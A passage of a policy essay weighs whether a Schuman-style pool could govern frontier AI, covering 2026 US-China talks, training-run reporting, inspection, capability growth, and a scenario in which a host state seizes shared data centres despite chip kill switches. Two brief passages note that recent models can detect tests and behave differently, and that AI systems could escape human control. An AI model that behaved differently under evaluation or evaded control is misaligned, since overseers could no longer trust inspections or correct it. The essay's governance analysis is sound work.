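The exchange may not appeal to either government. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, Washington has little reason to give up a control that works, and Beijing has little interest in what Washington could offer. Trading the controls away early makes sense only if they are going to fail. Monnet could see West German steelmakers pressing against their production ceiling, but experts disagree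 about how soon Chinese chips will catch up.

China would also have to believe that the terms were fair. According to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, described in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons. China would see a project in which the United States held 52 percent of the votes much as the Soviet Union saw the 1946 plan.

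No country could guarantee such a bargain. American troops protected both France and West Germany while the United States stayed outside their pool, but no outside power protects both the United States and China. Europe is too weak to take on that role. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that Europe had little leverage and depended on American security guarantees. The UN Security Council, to which the IAEA reports violations, could not be the guarantor either, because the United States and China both have a veto there.

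Mutual fear, rather than a guarantor, might make both governments keep an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each power could deter the other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the data centres it would need. Such threats could also lead to war if one government mistook an ordinary training run for an attempt at dominance.

In an American-led pool of allies, the United States would be both the guarantor and the strongest member. It could protect the other members from China, but they would have no protector against the United States itself.

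### The talks of 2026

So far the American and Chinese governments have discussed how to avoid accidents and misunderstandings. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

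After a summit in Washington later that month, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign ministry confirmed the channel and said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described these as useful steps but not a breakthrough.

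When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on one rule, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

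If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call through the incident channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. But Chinese officials would have to take the American explanation on trust, because the channel gives them no right to inspect anything. The rule on military operations covers how armies use AI and does not limit what anyone builds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement and argued for a détente based on one. The autumn's promises move slightly in that direction but involve no pooling.

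### Private companies under a common authority

The High Authority dealt with steel firms directly, without asking their governments. This part of the design suits AI well because private companies build most frontier models, and Ferguson counts only about five serious competitors, or a dozen at most. These companies could keep their owners and profits, as the steel firms did, and still report their training runs to a common authority.

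An American order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Britain relies on voluntary testing. Ansari found that none of the three had an independent technical way to check the companies' figures.

The US government would be the main obstacle. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and an order that Trump signed in June only asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. A government that does not want its own officials to regulate these companies is very unlikely to let foreign officials do it. That could change. In a poll that Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans thought AI needed regulation, and in June the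 government made Anthropic withdraw two models when it saw a security risk.

Trade secrets would make inspection harder even if a government were willing. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose proprietary information. An AI authority would also need expert staff. Many of the High Authority's experts came from the steel and coal cartels, and an AI authority would have to recruit from an even smaller group. Ferguson puts the number of elite AI engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, and most of them presumably work for the companies that the authority would inspect.

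Direct powers over firms would also fail when they were needed most. If a common authority and a national government gave a company opposite orders, the company would probably obey the government, because the government has police to enforce its orders.

### Twenty-six months

Schuman made the offer on 9 May 1950, and the treaty came into force about 26 months later, on 23 July 1952. The industry barely changed during the negotiations. West German steel output did not quite triple over the decade.

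AI changes much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. Over the time it took to set up the coal and steel pool, that would give:

26 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 7 doublings, and 2⁷ = 128

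The best public models could already handle tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tests. Multiplying that by 128 gives about 3,450 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. By the time governments ratified the treaty, the AI in use would be a different kind from the one they had in mind when talks began.

This is only an illustration. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another two years, and METR warned that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, 26 months would bring fewer than four doublings, or about a 13-fold increase. A model that succeeds half the time is too unreliable for many purposes, and the length of the software tasks it can complete is a poor guide to its military power or danger.

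Negotiators could allow for some of this by writing a procedure into the treaty instead of a fixed number. Forethought's draft lets the project change its threshold for training runs as methods improve. Members would also have to replace the draft treaty within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Governments could save time by applying an agreement provisionally while parliaments debated it. For the Coal and Steel Community, 15 of the 26 months between the offer and entry into force came after the signing.

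The waiting period would be less fair than in the 1950s, however. Allied controls continued to limit West German steel while the Six negotiated. American export controls would continue to limit China during talks on AI, but nothing comparable would limit American companies. Beijing would have reason to suspect Washington of stalling.

### Preventing war and preventing loss of control

The Six wanted to stop one government from attacking another. Many people who want to pool AI also worry that AI systems will escape human control, and that could happen without an aggressor. Two governments could keep every promise, approve a training run together and still produce a system that neither could control.

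This makes cooperation easier in one respect. France could lose from a stronger Germany, but nobody gains if an AI system escapes everyone's control, so each government has a reason to warn the other about accidents and to share safety methods that work. Sharing those methods may still reveal secrets. The review of nuclear analogies describes Ding's research on American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing over nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

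Inspection is harder for AI than for uranium, because recent models can detect a test and behave differently. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Inspectors might confirm that a company used the declared chips and ran the agreed tests without knowing whether the model is safe.

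The new purpose also requires a stronger pool. A weak coal and steel pool could still help to calm French fears, but easing two governments' fears of each other does not make an AI system safer. To prevent loss of control, a common authority would have to stop its members from training a dangerous model even when all of them wanted to go ahead, whereas the High Authority could not even limit coal production in 1959.

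A pool that builds AI jointly might bring the danger closer. Forethought concedes that a joint project's larger training runs would speed up AI development, but accepts this because the project would be better able to pause. This tradeoff makes sense only if the members would actually pause.

### A host state seizes the data centres

Suppose the nine founders in Forethought's plan have built their project with two million chips, half in the United States and half spread among the other members. The American government then surrounds the sites on its territory, sends the foreign staff home and orders the operators to work only for it.

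The other members find out almost at once, because their staff and connections disappear. This warning is as clear as the expulsion of inspectors from steel mills would have been in the 1950s. But a government that expelled inspectors then would still have needed months to turn steel into tanks, while this one already has a working AI system.

The other leaders try the kill switches. A switch that needs a stop signal fails if soldiers have cut the cable. A better kind stops each chip unless it keeps receiving permission. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip has an allowance that runs down as it works, and only a new coded licence can top it up, so cutting the cable would eventually stop the chips. If a licence lasts 30 days, a million chips of the kind in the earlier example could still do about 10²⁷ calculations before stopping, which is the most that Forethought's draft treaty would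 allow in a training run without permission. Daily licences would reduce this to about a thirtieth, but a lost connection or a quarrel among the members could then halt the whole project within a day.

These switches are still at the research stage, so a project that started today would have to do without them. The United States would also be the member best able to defeat them. It could not take apart a million chips one by one, but it might have persuaded an American chip designer years earlier to include a way around the licence.

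Splitting the encrypted weights would protect the stored copies but not the model that was running when the soldiers arrived. Chips can shield data while they process it, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that the available versions of this protection did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and frontier models need many. Once American officials had copied the weights to other data centres, the kill switches on the shared chips would hardly matter.

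Dispersing the sites helps the other members more than it hinders the United States. They would still have a million chips and enough founders to decrypt the model and keep using it, so the United States would have no monopoly. But it has far more compute than the others, so it could probably pull ahead before long. The others could refuse to supply chipmaking machines, but that would change little in the first months and start to hurt the United States in a few years.

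If the Netherlands seized its site instead, it might get a tenth of the chips and would have few others. The remaining members could cut it off from later models, but it would still have a copy of the current one. Adding sites therefore reduces how much computing power any one host can seize, but increases the risk that the model leaks. Because of that risk, the United States and China would be unlikely to put a shared frontier model on each other's soil.

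### What carries over, and between whom

Denying access to frontier AI works mainly between the United States and its allies, and the United States holds most of that power. It can quickly cut off their models and chips, while the Netherlands and Japan can slow its supply of new chips. The United States and China can each build frontier AI alone, so a pool could keep it from both of them only if they agreed to halt development and could find each other's hidden data centres.

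Of the conditions behind the European pools, early warning holds best for frontier AI. Inspectors with today's tools could count chips, notice a large new site and report that a host had shut them out. Allies could arrange such inspections within a few years. The United States and China could start by measuring power use and heat, some of which can be done without access to the sites. To learn much more they would need mutual inspections, and their 2026 talks produced no such inspections. Even good inspections would give less notice than they did for steel, because they would miss a stolen model or a better training method.

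The United States and the countries that supply its chip industry depend heavily on each other, much as Lorraine and the Ruhr were meant to. The United States and China are becoming less interdependent. Bessent says that Washington wants only to reduce its risks, not to separate the two economies, but in AI the United States is restricting sales to China, and China is learning to do without them.

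Mid-sized states seem best placed to reassure one another, since none of them could dominate a joint project. An American-led pool could give allies regular information and a vote on major decisions, though the seizure example suggests that they would rely on American restraint as much as on these safeguards. China and the United States could use their incident channel to reassure each other about accidents. To calm fears about each other's intentions, they would need a settlement like the one France and West Germany reached, in which each accepted the other's recovery and strength. Neither government has offered that in AI, and Washington still describes its own lead as the best defence against Chinese models.
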